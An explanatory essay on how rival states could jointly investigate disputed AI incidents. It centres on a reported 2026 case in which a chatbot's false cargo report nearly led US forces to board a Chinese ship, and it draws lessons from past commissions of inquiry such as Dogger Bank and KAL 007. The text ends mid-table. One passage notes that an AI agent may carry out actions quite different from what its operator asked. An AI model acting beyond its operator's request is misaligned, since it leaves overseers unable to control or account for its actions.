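# How rival states could jointly investigate a serious AI incident they dispute

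## What has to be settled when states dispute an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. Sometimes people in one country build or run a system that causes harm in another. The two governments may give different accounts, and neither has much reason to take the other's word. States have faced the same difficulty with shelled fishing boats, downed airliners, poison gas and computer intrusions, and since the start of the twentieth century they have tried investigating such events together or having outsiders do it. In a joint investigation, both sides of a dispute, or people both have agreed on, examine the evidence and report what they find.

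### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's mistake. They stopped in time, so this was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The public learned of it on 18 September, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article describes how a false report circulated in the US military that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

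The report began with an analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs the US military's commando forces. The analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. According to CNN's story, as retold in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (material from intercepted communications) and gave a wrong answer about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn that answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it on. The familiar format apparently made it look like any other intelligence product.

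CNN had four sources, but fewer than four confirmed each part of its account. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces a passage of CNN's text in which two of the four said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other source said that military planes were in the air. Officials looked harder at the intelligence report only just before the operation, when they learned that AI had helped to produce it and found the error. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions.

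So no documents or official finding support the public account, and within hours it had changed in a way that would matter a good deal to an investigator. In CNN's text, the analyst used the chatbot and other officials caught the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* said the analyst discovered that AI had generated the report.

Suppose the boarding had gone ahead and people had died. Washington could have explained that a chatbot misread a cargo list and an analyst trusted it. Beijing would have had good reason to doubt this explanation, because it makes an armed attack on a Chinese ship sound like a clerical error, and a government that wanted to stop the ship for other reasons could have made up the same story afterwards.

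To rule that out, Chinese officials would have needed to see what the analyst typed and what the chatbot returned, with some assurance that nobody had edited either. They would also have needed the material the chatbot drew on, to tell a misreading from a faithful summary of bad intelligence. They would have wanted to question the analyst and to see the orders that followed, to check that commanders acted on this report and had no other motive. But some of the material the chatbot drew on was signals intelligence about a Chinese ship. Although it was among the best evidence of an honest mistake, Washington would have been least willing to share it, because it could show China which communications the United States is able to intercept.

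American officials would have had doubts too. The ship's owner and crew knew what they had loaded, and the officials would have wondered whether the manifest China produced after the shooting was the one the ship had sailed with.

### Four questions that disputes run together

The question "Was it an AI accident?" contains at least four others: what happened, which system did it, who operated the system, and whether a state is responsible. The first calls for fact-finding, which establishes events without necessarily deciding who was at fault. The second and third are matters of attribution, a finding that a particular system, person, group or state carried out an act. The fourth, state responsibility, is a legal conclusion that an act counts as the state's own and broke one of its obligations.

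Even if both governments agreed that the ship incident involved a false report, a boarding party and deaths, they would still not know which system was at fault. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Even the product's name would not show where the error arose. It might have come from the model itself, software that fetched documents for it, a garbled intercept, or a badly worded question. AI was also used to write up the findings, which might have removed doubts that the first answer contained. The public account does not show that this happened, but an investigator would have to check.

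States may dispute whether AI played any part in an incident. In late February 2026, a missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children, in a war in which the US military reportedly used AI at scale to select targets for the first time. Investigators found two main failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Former military leaders told Semafor that the Revolutionary Guard complex in Minab would have been a target chosen in advance from intelligence and satellite imagery, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. This account is plausible, but it appears to come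 largely from the American side, and Iran has no way to check it.

Investigators who know which AI system was involved may still not know who was operating it. A company may run a commercial model in its own data centres for millions of customers, while a government agency runs a copy of the same model on a closed network. If the developer has published the model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves), anyone with enough computing power can run it. The question is harder to settle when the system is an AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out a series of actions with little or no step-by-step human direction. The person who started the agent may have asked for something quite different from what it did.

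Even in the ship case, where the operator is broadly known, "operated" can refer to what several people did. One person typed the questions, and others presumably decided which tools analysts could use with classified material and what checks a report had to pass. Schuler reports that CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information, and that different organisations used different systems and safety procedures. China could therefore learn the analyst's name and still not know whether the analyst had broken a rule, followed one, or worked where no rule existed.

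The last question is whether a state is legally responsible for what happened. The usual starting point is the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under them, a state answers for the conduct of its own organs, even when an official exceeds instructions, so the actions of a US military analyst and of a boarding party would count as American conduct. But the articles also require a breach of an obligation, and the facts about the chatbot would not settle whether there was one. The law of naval warfare lets a warship stop and search a neutral merchant ship outside neutral waters if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is liable to capture, for instance because it carries contraband. Two lawyers who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether a polished report that nobody had checked supplies reasonable grounds.

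States do not always have to answer these questions in order, either. The United States would be responsible for the boarding whichever chatbot the analyst had used, so the two governments could settle responsibility, and even compensation, without naming the system. A government with a secret model to protect might prefer that. The drawback is that outsiders would not learn whether other tools have the same fault, and CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Governments usually can't skip identifying the system's operator when it may be private. The 2001 articles generally treat a private person's act as the state's own only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopted it, so investigators have to know who ran the system before they can decide whether the state is responsible.

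### What an investigating body needs

A commission of inquiry is a body that states set up by agreement to establish the facts of a dispute between them. Its mandate is the written terms that say which questions it may answer. States bargain hard over mandates because leaving out any of the four questions limits what the commission can report. If its mandate had covered only what happened, a commission on the ship could have reported that false intelligence led to a fatal boarding, but not which system produced that intelligence or who should have caught the error.

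Access is both the right and the practical ability to reach sites, records, witnesses and physical or digital evidence. A right to read a military command's records is little use if the command has already deleted them, or if the investigators have nobody who can interpret them. Inspectors in other fields have sometimes worked under managed access, with agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the question, for example by covering equipment or sampling only some rooms. Under similar limits, a commission might have read the analyst's exchange with the chatbot with the intercepts blacked out. But the intercepts are closely related to the question in this case, because investigators would need to read them to tell whether the chatbot misread its material.

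Chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence and when, which investigators use to show that nobody altered it. Tampering often leaves marks on physical evidence but may leave none in a text file, so the record has to begin in the first hours, when only people working for the state or company under suspicion are in a position to keep it.

States also have to settle the standard of proof, which is how sure investigators must be before they state a finding. Some bodies require only that a claim be more likely than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. People acted on much less in the ship case, where commanders prepared an armed boarding based on one report and CNN published a story based on four anonymous sources. Both choices may have been defensible under time pressure, but neither basis would be enough for a finding that one state had wrongly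 killed another's sailors. A commission can also meet its standard on some questions and not others, so it helps if its report gives the level of confidence for each finding.

### The evidence and who holds it

The evidence available to investigators of an AI incident is mostly digital, and whoever built or ran the system holds most of it.

| Evidence | What it can help to show | Who usually holds it |
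|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Which model was in use, and how it behaves when investigators run it | The developer; an agency or customer with its own copy; anyone, if the developer has published them |
| Logs (stored records of inputs, outputs and actions) | What the system received, produced and did, and in what order | The company or agency running the system |
| Instructions given to the model | Whether a person asked for the harmful act, and what limits applied | The developer, the organisation that set up the tool, and the user |
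| Network records | Which machines communicated, and when | Internet and cloud companies, the operator, and sometimes the victim |
| Staff testimony | What people knew, intended and checked | The individuals, whose employer or government may forbid them to speak |

How much evidence the injured state holds depends on the kind of harm. If an AI agent breaks into a country's computers, the victim has its own network records of the intrusion and can start investigating without anyone's permission. China would have had a damaged ship, witnesses and perhaps radio traffic, which would have helped show what happened at sea but not why the Americans came.

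Sharing a model's weights with foreign investigators poses a separate problem, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Handing them over means giving away the product or, in a military case, the capability. To reproduce the mistake, investigators would also need the same instructions and documents the model was given, and even then it might respond differently. Evidence is also lost without any intent to hide it, because companies routinely replace models and delete old logs.

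The Chinese analysts who commented on CNN's story did not ask for any of this material. Shen Yi of Fudan University told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that cooperation with Washington need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). Shen was talking about keeping a technical failure from growing into a security crisis, and for that purpose the point seems right. An official can warn a counterpart that a report was wrong without sharing any of these things, and the channel that the two governments agreed in September 2026 might carry such a warning. But the things Shen would leave out are a large part of what an investigation after a loss of life would have to examine.

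### When a finding counts as credible

A commission with a good mandate and wide access can still fail to persuade anyone. We can compare the disputed investigations since 1904 by whether the accused state accepted the finding, whether states outside the dispute relied on it, and whether it held up against new evidence.

Acceptance by the accused state is much too strict to be the only test, even though a finding that both sides accept ends the argument. A state that admits to a wrongful killing may owe compensation, expose its officers to prosecution and lose face at home, and better evidence does not reduce those consequences. If acceptance were the only test, an accused state could make even a flawless investigation count as a failure by rejecting its findings.

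A state may also accept a finding because the alternatives are worse for it. If the ship had been boarded, the United States would have been the accused state, and a finding that the chatbot was responsible would have been about the mildest it could expect. Outsiders would therefore have learned almost nothing from American agreement but a lot from Chinese agreement, because China would have been giving up a graver charge.

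Judging a finding by whether outside states rely on it avoids the veto. These states may vote on the finding, impose sanctions because of it, or change their own safety rules. But allies tend to support their own side, so reliance is more informative when it comes from states that have no stake in the result or that lose something by agreeing. Checking the finding against new evidence is the test that is hardest to manipulate, but it is also the slowest, and it depends on more evidence emerging, often from the archives of the state that lost the argument. In the ship case, the cargo documents could confirm or overturn the present account, as could the analyst's exchange with the chatbot, if the US military has kept it.

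## Commissions of inquiry from 1899 to 1962 and the Dogger Bank case

States first wrote general rules for commissions of inquiry at a peace conference in The Hague in 1899. The six short articles, as they appear in the University of Minnesota's text of the *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, only recommend a commission "as far as circumstances allow", and only for factual disputes that involve "neither honour nor vital interests". A government could therefore refuse by declaring that its honour was at stake, and nobody had the authority to contradict it.

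Two states that wanted a commission had to sign a special agreement defining the facts it would examine and the powers of its members. Unless they agreed otherwise, each state named two members, and those four chose a fifth. Both states promised to supply evidence "as fully as they may think possible", so each could decide how much of its evidence the commission saw. The report could contain only a statement of facts, and each government kept "entire freedom" to decide what to do about it.

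### The shooting on the Dogger Bank

Britain and Russia were the first to use these rules, after Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in October 1904. Russia was at war with Japan, and its Baltic Fleet was sailing to the Far East under Vice-Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky. Russian agents had warned him that torpedo boats, small fast craft that could sink a battleship at night, might attack him in European waters. The fullest account of what followed is the commission's report. The US ambassador in London sent an English translation of it to Washington in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (Choate, 1905).

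On the evening of 21 October the transport Kamchatka, which had dropped behind with engine trouble, met a Swedish vessel and some others and opened fire on them. Her captain radioed that she was "attacked on all sides by torpedo boats". Rozhestvensky estimated that boats 50 miles behind him could catch up at about one in the morning, and he told his ships to keep a closer watch.

At about one, his division came upon some thirty steam trawlers from Hull at their usual fishing ground on the Dogger Bank, a shallow part of the North Sea. Another Russian admiral had already turned a searchlight on the same boats, seen that they were harmless and sailed on. Officers on Rozhestvensky's flagship saw a green rocket, which was the trawlers' signal for which side to fish from. Then they saw a dark vessel about two nautical miles away that seemed to be bearing down on them. The lookouts took it for a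 torpedo boat when they saw it in the searchlight, and Rozhestvensky gave the order to fire.

The firing lasted ten to twelve minutes. It killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank the trawler Crane and damaged five other trawlers. Russian shells also struck a Russian cruiser, the Aurora. The warships sailed on without helping the fishermen.

Britain was Japan's ally, and some British newspapers called for war. The historian Jan Lemnitzer, in The Conversation's *Churkin’s promise*, writes that Britain threatened to use the Royal Navy to keep the Russian fleet from leaving Vigo, the Spanish port where it had stopped. France was allied to Russia and had just settled its colonial quarrels with Britain, so it had a great deal to lose from a war between them. France suggested a commission under the 1899 rules, and Britain and Russia agreed, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger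 Bank Case*. Lemnitzer credits the British foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, with combining such a commission with elements of a court martial. The two accounts are compatible if France proposed the procedure and Lansdowne changed its purpose.

### Bargaining over blame

Lansdowne's change caused the main quarrel over the mandate. A November 1904 press cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, reports that the Russian newspaper Novoe Vremya resented Britain's attempt to turn a factual inquiry into one about culpability. Some also worried that people would misread "degree of blame" as "degree of punishment".

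Britain largely got its way. The UK Treaty Series' *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904), which the two governments signed on 25 November, opens by citing the 1899 articles and "questions of fact". Its second article then required the commission to report on where responsibility lay and how much blame attached to British or Russian subjects, or to those of other countries. Including other countries left room for the Russian version of events, in which Japanese torpedo boats had made a sneak attack. Because the article referred to subjects, the commission could blame an admiral without declaring that Russia itself had broken the law. The declaration did not mention punishment, and The Spectator (1904) pointed out that Britain would have to rely on a separate Russian assurance that the guilty would be punished.

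Papers Past's *Scope of the Enquiry* records hopes in early November for a panel of neutral jurists assisted by naval experts. The governments settled on five admirals instead. Britain, Russia, France and the United States each chose one of their own. Those four were to agree on a fifth, and if they could not, the Emperor of Austria would name him. The Bush Advocate's *Britain and Russia* (1904) carried a cable of 1 December reporting that the emperor had picked "an Admiral of Spain", which must be a garbled version of Admiral Hermann von Spaun, of the Austro-Hungarian navy. The four admirals can hardly have reached a deadlock by then, since the commission did not sit until January, so the governments seem to have gone straight to the emperor.

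Decisions needed three votes out of five, so neither Britain nor Russia could win without persuading at least two outsiders. One of the outsiders, Admiral Fournier, came from the navy of France, Russia's ally.

### The hearings in Paris

The British member, Admiral Beaumont, pressed for public sittings and got reporters admitted while the commission took evidence, according to Papers Past's *The North Sea Commission*. Lemnitzer compares the hearings to a criminal trial, with representatives of each government cross-examining the other's witnesses and experts. Hull fishermen testified, and Russia sent four officers. In their closing argument, summarised in Papers Past's *North Sea Commission*, the Russian agents said that circumstances at the Dogger Bank had justified a commander in firing, so Rozhestvensky and his officers were not responsible.

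The fishermen could describe what had happened to them, but only Russia had the warships' logs and the men who had aimed the guns. Rozhestvensky had sailed on with his fleet, so the commission used his written report. The naval historian Julian Corbett later wrote that Russia had concealed the damage to the Aurora, which the British discovered by intercepting a wireless message, and had produced neither the ship's logs nor any of its officers.

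### What the admirals agreed on

The commission reported on 26 February 1905. Its members marked most of the important findings as unanimous or as the view of a majority.

| Finding | Support |
|---|---|
| The trawlers committed no hostile act | Unanimous |
| Rozhestvensky personally did all he could to prevent fire on boats recognised as trawlers | Unanimous |
| He had enough doubt about the danger afterwards to justify sailing on | Unanimous |
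| His standing orders on opening fire were not excessive in wartime | Majority |
| Responsibility for the firing and its results lay with him | Majority |
| There were no torpedo boats present, and opening fire was not justifiable | Majority, with the Russian member's dissent in the text |
| The firing to starboard went on longer than necessary | Majority |
| It was regrettable that, when passing through the Strait of Dover, he did not tell the authorities of the neighbouring maritime powers that the trawlers needed help | Majority |
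| What the ships were firing at | Undetermined; the report offers conjectures |
| Why the firing to port continued | Undetermined |

Both open questions depended on evidence that Russia held. On the target, the admirals suggested that the lookouts might have mistaken the Aurora, seen from astern and apparently without lights, for a torpedo boat. They presented this as a supposition, and it was charitable to the Russians because it attributed the shooting to an optical illusion.

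The Russian member, Admiral Dubasov, signed a report that contradicted his government's whole case. He could do so partly because the report recorded his disagreement in the same paragraph as the finding he rejected. There he "expresses the conviction" that suspicious vessels approaching with hostile intent had provoked the fire, and readers could see that four admirals from four other navies thought otherwise. He is the only dissenter the report identifies. The unidentified member who had doubts about the standing orders may well have been British.

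Papers Past's *The North Sea Outrage*, by the London correspondent of the Otago Witness, retells a Paris newspaper's account of the private deliberations. In this account, Beaumont wanted the report to state that Rozhestvensky "had no right to fire". Dubasov replied that he would not sign such a text, and he might have been able to block the report because the declaration called for every member's signature. Fournier persuaded the British and American admirals to give way. Dubasov also said he had proof that the torpedo boats existed but did not wish to produce it. If he did say this, the claim failed to win a majority. The correspondent was openly hostile to Russia and blamed the shooting on drunkenness, so the dialogue should be read with some caution, but the story fits the wording that the admirals published.

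The report's last paragraph states that the findings were not "of a nature to cast any discredit" on the military qualities or humanity of Rozhestvensky or his men. British readers found this absurd, because the report had already found that Rozhestvensky fired without justification and sailed away without reporting that the boats needed help. The paragraph was illogical, but it withdrew none of the earlier findings and gave the Russian government something to show at home. Softening "no right to fire" to "not justifiable" was a slightly bigger concession, though it did not change the meaning.

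### Whether the commission prevented a war

Russia accepted the result and paid Britain about $300,000. Lemnitzer notes that contemporaries credited the commission with preventing a war, but the timing makes that doubtful. The British government told its navy on 11 November that the crisis was over, two weeks before the declaration and more than three months before the report. Russia was losing one war and was in no position to fight another, while Britain had been seeking an understanding with Russia for years. Both governments wanted to end the crisis peacefully, and their agreement to hold an inquiry did much to achieve that before the admirals heard any witnesses.

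Still, the content of the report mattered. A few days before it came out, Reuters falsely reported that the findings went against Britain on nearly every main point, and the Otago Witness correspondent described public anger almost as dangerous as in the first days after the shooting. People accepted that Britain was bound by the result, but many said they would never tolerate arbitration again. A verdict that ignored the fishermen's evidence might have reopened the quarrel, even though both governments wanted to end it. By the earlier tests, I think Russia's acceptance of the report proves less than the fact that its central finding has held up. Nobody has since identified a Japanese torpedo boat, or any other foreign warship, near the trawlers that night.

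### The revision of 1907

At the second Hague conference, in 1907, Russia tried to remove the formal limit that confined commissions to fact-finding. Other delegations refused, according to Lemnitzer, because they feared laying the groundwork for an international criminal court. The conference also kept the exception for honour and vital interests, although the Dogger Bank case had plainly involved Russian honour.

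The delegates added mostly procedure. The *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, in the Centre for International Law's text, allows each side to appoint agents and lawyers and requires each to give the other its documents and list of witnesses. The commission may visit a site if the state that controls the territory permits it. Witnesses speak separately, without reading from a draft, and the president questions them. The sittings are private, but the commission reads out its report in public.

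Two changes dealt with problems that the Paris commission had run into or narrowly avoided. If a member refuses to sign, the report records the refusal and remains valid, so a threat like Dubasov's would be much less effective. Under the default method of appointment, only one of the two members that each side names may be its own national. Access to evidence hardly changed, because the parties still supplied it as fully as they thought possible.

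### The Tubantia and the Red Crusader

The Dutch liner Tubantia sank in the North Sea in March 1916, while the Netherlands was neutral. Germany and the Netherlands did not agree on an inquiry until 1921. The panel had a Swiss president and naval officers from the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark and Sweden. The International Commission of Inquiry (1922) relied on testimony from sailors who had seen a torpedo's wake and on scraps of metal recovered from the ship's lifeboats. Two of the scraps bore the number 2033, and the German Admiralty had itself identified them in 1916 as pieces of a torpedo from the submarine UB 13.

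Germany argued that UB 13 had fired this torpedo at a British destroyer ten days earlier and missed, and that the Tubantia had run into it as it floated. The submarine's original log had perished with other records during the retreat from Flanders or the German revolution, and the commission had only an unauthenticated copy. Experts on currents disagreed about where a floating torpedo would have drifted. The commission could not rule the theory out, but it thought the size of the hole pointed to an explosion several metres below the waterline.

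The chain of custody also had a gap. The Dutch guarded the two lifeboats with the numbered scraps as soon as they found them, but they found one more than two weeks after the sinking and the other nearly four weeks after it. In theory, an enemy of Germany could have planted the metal. The commission dismissed this for lack of proof. It said it was convinced that a German submarine had sunk the ship, but left open whether the commander had known what he was attacking. The German member signed. Germany, which had accused Britain of the sinking, promised to pay an indemnity within weeks, according to the Press' *Echo of the War* (1922).

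In May 1961 a Danish fisheries inspection ship, the Niels Ebbesen, arrested the British trawler Red Crusader off the Faroe Islands. The trawler fled with two Danish sailors locked up on board, and the Danish captain fired on her. The two governments set up a panel with no British or Danish members, made up of a Belgian law professor, a French legal adviser and a Dutch shipping official. They agreed in their *Exchange of Notes* (UK Treaty Series, 1961) to submit written arguments, hold the hearings in private, let each side question the other's witnesses and accept the findings as final. Britain sent its attorney-general to lead its case, the government told Parliament (Hansard, 1961).

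The findings went partly against each side. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Red Crusader Incident* reports that the trawler had been inside the fishing limit for fourteen minutes with her gear not stowed, that there was no proof she had fished, and that her escape did not justify such violent action by the Danish captain. The finding about the captain is a judgment on the use of force, which goes well beyond a statement of facts, but it did not lead to a payment. Denmark had its own charges against the trawler and her skipper, and Hansard's *Scottish Trawler Red Crusader Incident* records that the two governments eventually dropped all claims while keeping their own views of the law. Although they had promised to accept the facts as final, they still had to negotiate what followed from them.

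### Why so few states used the procedure

According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Fact-finding / Commissions of Inquiry*, the court has administered only five such commissions since 1899, and the Red Crusader's was the most recent. The other two concerned a dispute between France and Italy, which ended in 1912 without a definite conclusion, and one between Spain and Germany over the steamer Tiger, which ended in 1918.

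The need for both sides to consent after the event probably explains this better than the ban on anything beyond facts. States could set the ban aside when they wanted to. Britain and Russia asked their commission to assign blame, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Steamship Tiger* notes that Spain and Germany also agreed in advance to accept their commission's decision. Consent is probably harder to get, because by then the accused government may already know what the evidence will show. In 1904 the Royal Navy made refusal dangerous for Russia. Most injured states can't make a comparable threat, and if the accused offers a joint inquiry, as Russia did in 2018 over the Salisbury poisoning, the other side may not agree to join.

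All five cases also concerned incidents at sea. The injured side usually had surviving witnesses and often a damaged hull, and the commissioners could learn much without entering a military base or reading secret files. Even so, the Dogger Bank commission could not establish why the port guns had kept firing, and the Tubantia commission could not establish what the submarine's commander had known.

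## Cold War cases in which the accused state held the evidence

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 off Sakhalin, an island on the Soviet Union's Pacific coast, and killed all 269 people on board. Flight 007 had left Anchorage, Alaska, for Seoul and had strayed steadily further north of its route for more than five hours. Investigators had no survivors to question, unlike in most of the earlier cases at sea, and Soviet divers found the wreck first and kept the discovery secret.

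The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, investigated the case twice, in 1983 without the flight recorders and in 1993 with them. Comparing the two inquiries gives an unusually direct measure of how much the missing evidence mattered.

### The first week

The Soviet account changed within five days. *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (Martynov, 1992) reviews the Soviet diplomatic files for the Russian Foreign Ministry. On 1 September, Soviet embassies told Washington and Tokyo that fighters had tried to guide an unidentified aircraft to an airfield, but that it had ignored them and flown on towards the Sea of Japan. On 6 September, Moscow admitted that an interceptor had carried out an order to "halt the flight". The United States had intercepted the Soviet pilots' radio calls and planned to release the transcript at the UN Security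 Council that day. Soviet diplomats there had orders not to discuss whether such intercepts were authentic, and to call them fabricated.

Within a week, evidence outside Soviet control had more or less settled who shot down the airliner. The two governments still disagreed about why it was there and what the Soviet commanders had thought it was. The Soviet government called the flight a planned American intelligence operation. President Reagan called the shooting a "terrorist act" and accused the Soviets of knowingly destroying a civilian airliner.

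### What ICAO could establish in 1983

On 16 September ICAO's Council, on which member governments sit, told the secretary general to establish the facts and technical aspects of the flight and its destruction. The ICAO secretary general explained to the Council in 1992 that this was not an ordinary accident investigation under Annex 13, the ICAO rules for states' own crash investigations. Moscow instructed its delegates to reject any ICAO inquiry, arguing that the Soviet Union should investigate the incident because it had happened on Soviet territory.

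ICAO's staff had radar data, air traffic recordings and the American transcript. They found no sign that the crew knew they were off course or that fighters were following them, but they could not establish why the airliner had strayed. Their report of December 1983 therefore listed hypotheses. One was that the crew had inadvertently flown almost the whole way on a constant magnetic heading, with the autopilot following the compass instead of the inertial navigation system, which calculates the aircraft's position from its own movements and steers it along a programmed route. Another was that the crew had entered their starting longitude wrongly by ten degrees when they set that system up. Either mistake could have taken the aircraft over Soviet territory, and the flight data recorder was the obvious way to choose between them. South Korea's observer later reminded the ICAO Council that the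 report had described the investigation as incomplete because some important material was missing.

In March 1984 the Council condemned the use of force by 20 votes to 2, with 9 abstentions. The Soviet delegation complained that the report had ignored its evidence of spying. According to a Soviet record, the Council's president told the delegation afterwards that it had convinced many developing countries that this charge had some merit. The delegation had a motive to exaggerate its success to Moscow, but the abstentions suggest that the report had not persuaded everyone. Theories that the flight was a spy mission were also popular in the West, where they were the subject of several books and television programmes.

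### The hidden recorders

The Soviet Union had found the recorders before ICAO finished its first report. In *Closing the File on Flight 007*, Murray Sayle (1993), a journalist who had followed the case for years, retells what the newspaper Izvestiya learned from the divers and other informants. Civilian divers from Murmansk reached the wreck on 17 or 18 October 1983, at a depth of about 170 metres. Soviet trawlers kept American and Japanese search ships at a distance, and one informant said that a ship dropped a false recorder with a sound beacon to mislead them.

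Experts in Moscow then read the tapes. In a memorandum dated 18 November, they told the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, that the aircraft had kept a constant magnetic heading and a steady altitude and had made no evasive manoeuvres. They had found no "outright proof" of an intelligence mission. They advised keeping the recorders secret and not giving them to ICAO.

Martynov records that ICAO's secretary general visited the Soviet Union from 11 to 17 November. The memorandum is dated the day after the visit ended, so the experts must have been working on the tapes while he was there. The official line for the visit was that the Soviet inquiry was held up by missing information from the United States, Japan, South Korea and ICAO. Two weeks later the Soviet Foreign Ministry sent Washington nine pages of questions about the flight. Martynov's review is stamped "top secret" but never mentions the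 recorders, so the diplomats who dealt with ICAO may not have known about them.

The Soviet Union hid the records for nine years. Mikhail Gorbachev assured Western investigators that no such records existed, according to the South China Morning Post's *KAL 007*. In October 1992, after the Soviet collapse, President Boris Yeltsin released the secret memorandum. The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Hands KAL Data to South Korea, U.S.* describes the Kremlin ceremony where he gave cockpit transcripts to American and Korean delegations and regretted that "our country did not tell the truth". Russia then gave South Korea the recorders' armoured containers and a copy of the voice tape. A copy would not carry the splices, corrosion and cut marks that might reveal tampering, and the ICAO Council later asked for the originals.

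### How ICAO completed the investigation

Delegations from Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan met in Moscow on 8 and 9 December 1992 and agreed to ask ICAO to finish its inquiry. All four had a stake in the result. The American representative told the ICAO Council that they wanted a competent national authority, chosen for its "objectivity and neutrality", to analyse the tapes. The Council agreed on 18 December and made the four countries observer states.

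ICAO's *Interim Report on the Progress of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* (1993) and the final report set out the steps. The team had four full-time members and two part-time. France had agreed in 1983 to examine any recorders, and on 7 January 1993 it signed an agreement that put its experts under ICAO's authority and covered confidentiality, transport and safekeeping. The next day Russia promised in writing to hand over the "original and unaltered" tapes. Russian representatives delivered them in Paris in front of the other observer states and the press.

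Technicians at the French accident investigation bureau began reading the tapes on 11 January, and a flight-test centre at Brétigny-sur-Orge later helped. Experts from all four observer states watched the whole process and took part in it, according to ICAO. If Russia had later claimed the French had misread the data, it would have had to explain why its own experts had not objected in the laboratory.

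The team then visited each observer state. In Washington it received a transcript of the Soviet fighters' radio calls from the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service. In South Korea it interviewed two crew members from another Korean airliner that had flown the route that night, and in Japan it met aviation and defence officials. In Russia it met three of the divers, ICAO reported, but it could not meet the fighter pilot. He was the most important living witness, but the team had only newspaper interviews with him, in five Izvestiya articles that Russia supplied. Russia was more forthcoming with its recordings of the pilots and command posts, which technicians played in a Canadian government laboratory.

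On 18 and 19 May the team explained its findings to the observers in Montreal and discussed the technical evidence with them. South Korea asked for a simulation of the flight, which was run at the airline's facilities in Seoul in early June, according to ICAO. The Council did not consider the report until 14 June, so the states involved had time to find mistakes before the public saw it.

### Whether the tapes were genuine

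Soviet and then Russian officials had held the tapes for nine years, and there was no outside record of what they had done with them. ICAO could not fill that gap in the chain of custody, so it examined the tapes for signs of alteration.

The voice recorder used a continuous loop of tape. Apart from the cut Soviet technicians had made to remove the tape, ICAO found only the splice the manufacturer had used to form the loop. Traces of mineral deposits were consistent with immersion in salt water, and the damage to the tape matched the damage to its housing. The investigators viewed the recorded tracks through a special film and found that their width and spacing matched that model's recording head. Faint interference from the aircraft's power supply ran through the recording, and they listened for changes in its frequency that might have revealed an edit.

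The data recorder's tape had four splices. Two were on either side of the last recorded data, and ICAO noted that tapes often broke at that point in a high-speed impact. The tape held about 27 hours of flying, including the aircraft's earlier journey to New York and back to Anchorage. ICAO could therefore compare the recorded headings at take-off and landing with the known runway directions.

The cross-checks against other countries' records are more persuasive, because a forger could not have changed those records. ICAO matched radio calls on the voice tape to Tokyo's air traffic control recording, and checked their timing against the data recorder, which had logged each press of the transmit button. It also calculated the aircraft's track from wind data and the recorded speed, heading and altitude. ICAO reported that this track matched the radar records after small corrections.

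The Soviet command recordings were harder to check. The American transcript covered what the fighter pilots said by radio but not the conversations between command posts, which are the main evidence of what the generals believed. ICAO found no contradiction between the Soviet recordings and other known information. Sayle thought the recordings must be real because they were so damaging to Russian military pride. His argument is reasonable, although Yeltsin's government may have been less reluctant to expose officers of a state that no longer existed.

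American evidence also had gaps. The original Anchorage air traffic tapes no longer existed, so ICAO had to work from certified copies. The US Air Force had reused a radar tape that might have shown whether anyone could have noticed the airliner leaving its route. The Justice Department told a court that reusing tapes was routine.

### What the recorders showed

ICAO's *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* (1993) confirmed the magnetic-heading hypothesis. About three minutes after take-off the aircraft settled on a heading of roughly 245 degrees, and it stayed within about half a degree of that until the attack. Only an autopilot could have held it so steadily. Either the crew had left the autopilot in heading mode, or they had switched to the inertial system too late, when the aircraft was already more than 7.5 nautical miles from the programmed route and the system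 could not pick it up. The autopilot would then have kept following the compass, with only small indicator panels to warn the crew. According to Sayle, these would have shown amber instead of green.

ICAO found that the Soviet command had assumed the aircraft was an RC-135, an American reconnaissance plane. Sayle explains how this could have happened. Soviet radar operators had been following a real RC-135 off Kamchatka under the number 6065. It faded from their screens, and when the airliner appeared in roughly the same area, they gave the airliner the same number. Later the airliner climbed from 33,000 to 35,000 feet with permission from air traffic control, and Soviet officers took the climb for evasion.

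The commanders disagreed more than the word "assumed" suggests. On the tapes, one general suggests the target might be a civilian aircraft. General Kornukov, who was giving the orders, replies, "What civilian?" and points out that it had flown over Kamchatka without identifying itself. A lieutenant colonel also thought it might be carrying passengers.

| Claim made in 1983 | What the later evidence showed |
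|---|---|
| Soviet: the airliner was on an intelligence mission | The autopilot held one compass heading by mistake, and Soviet experts had privately found no proof of spying |
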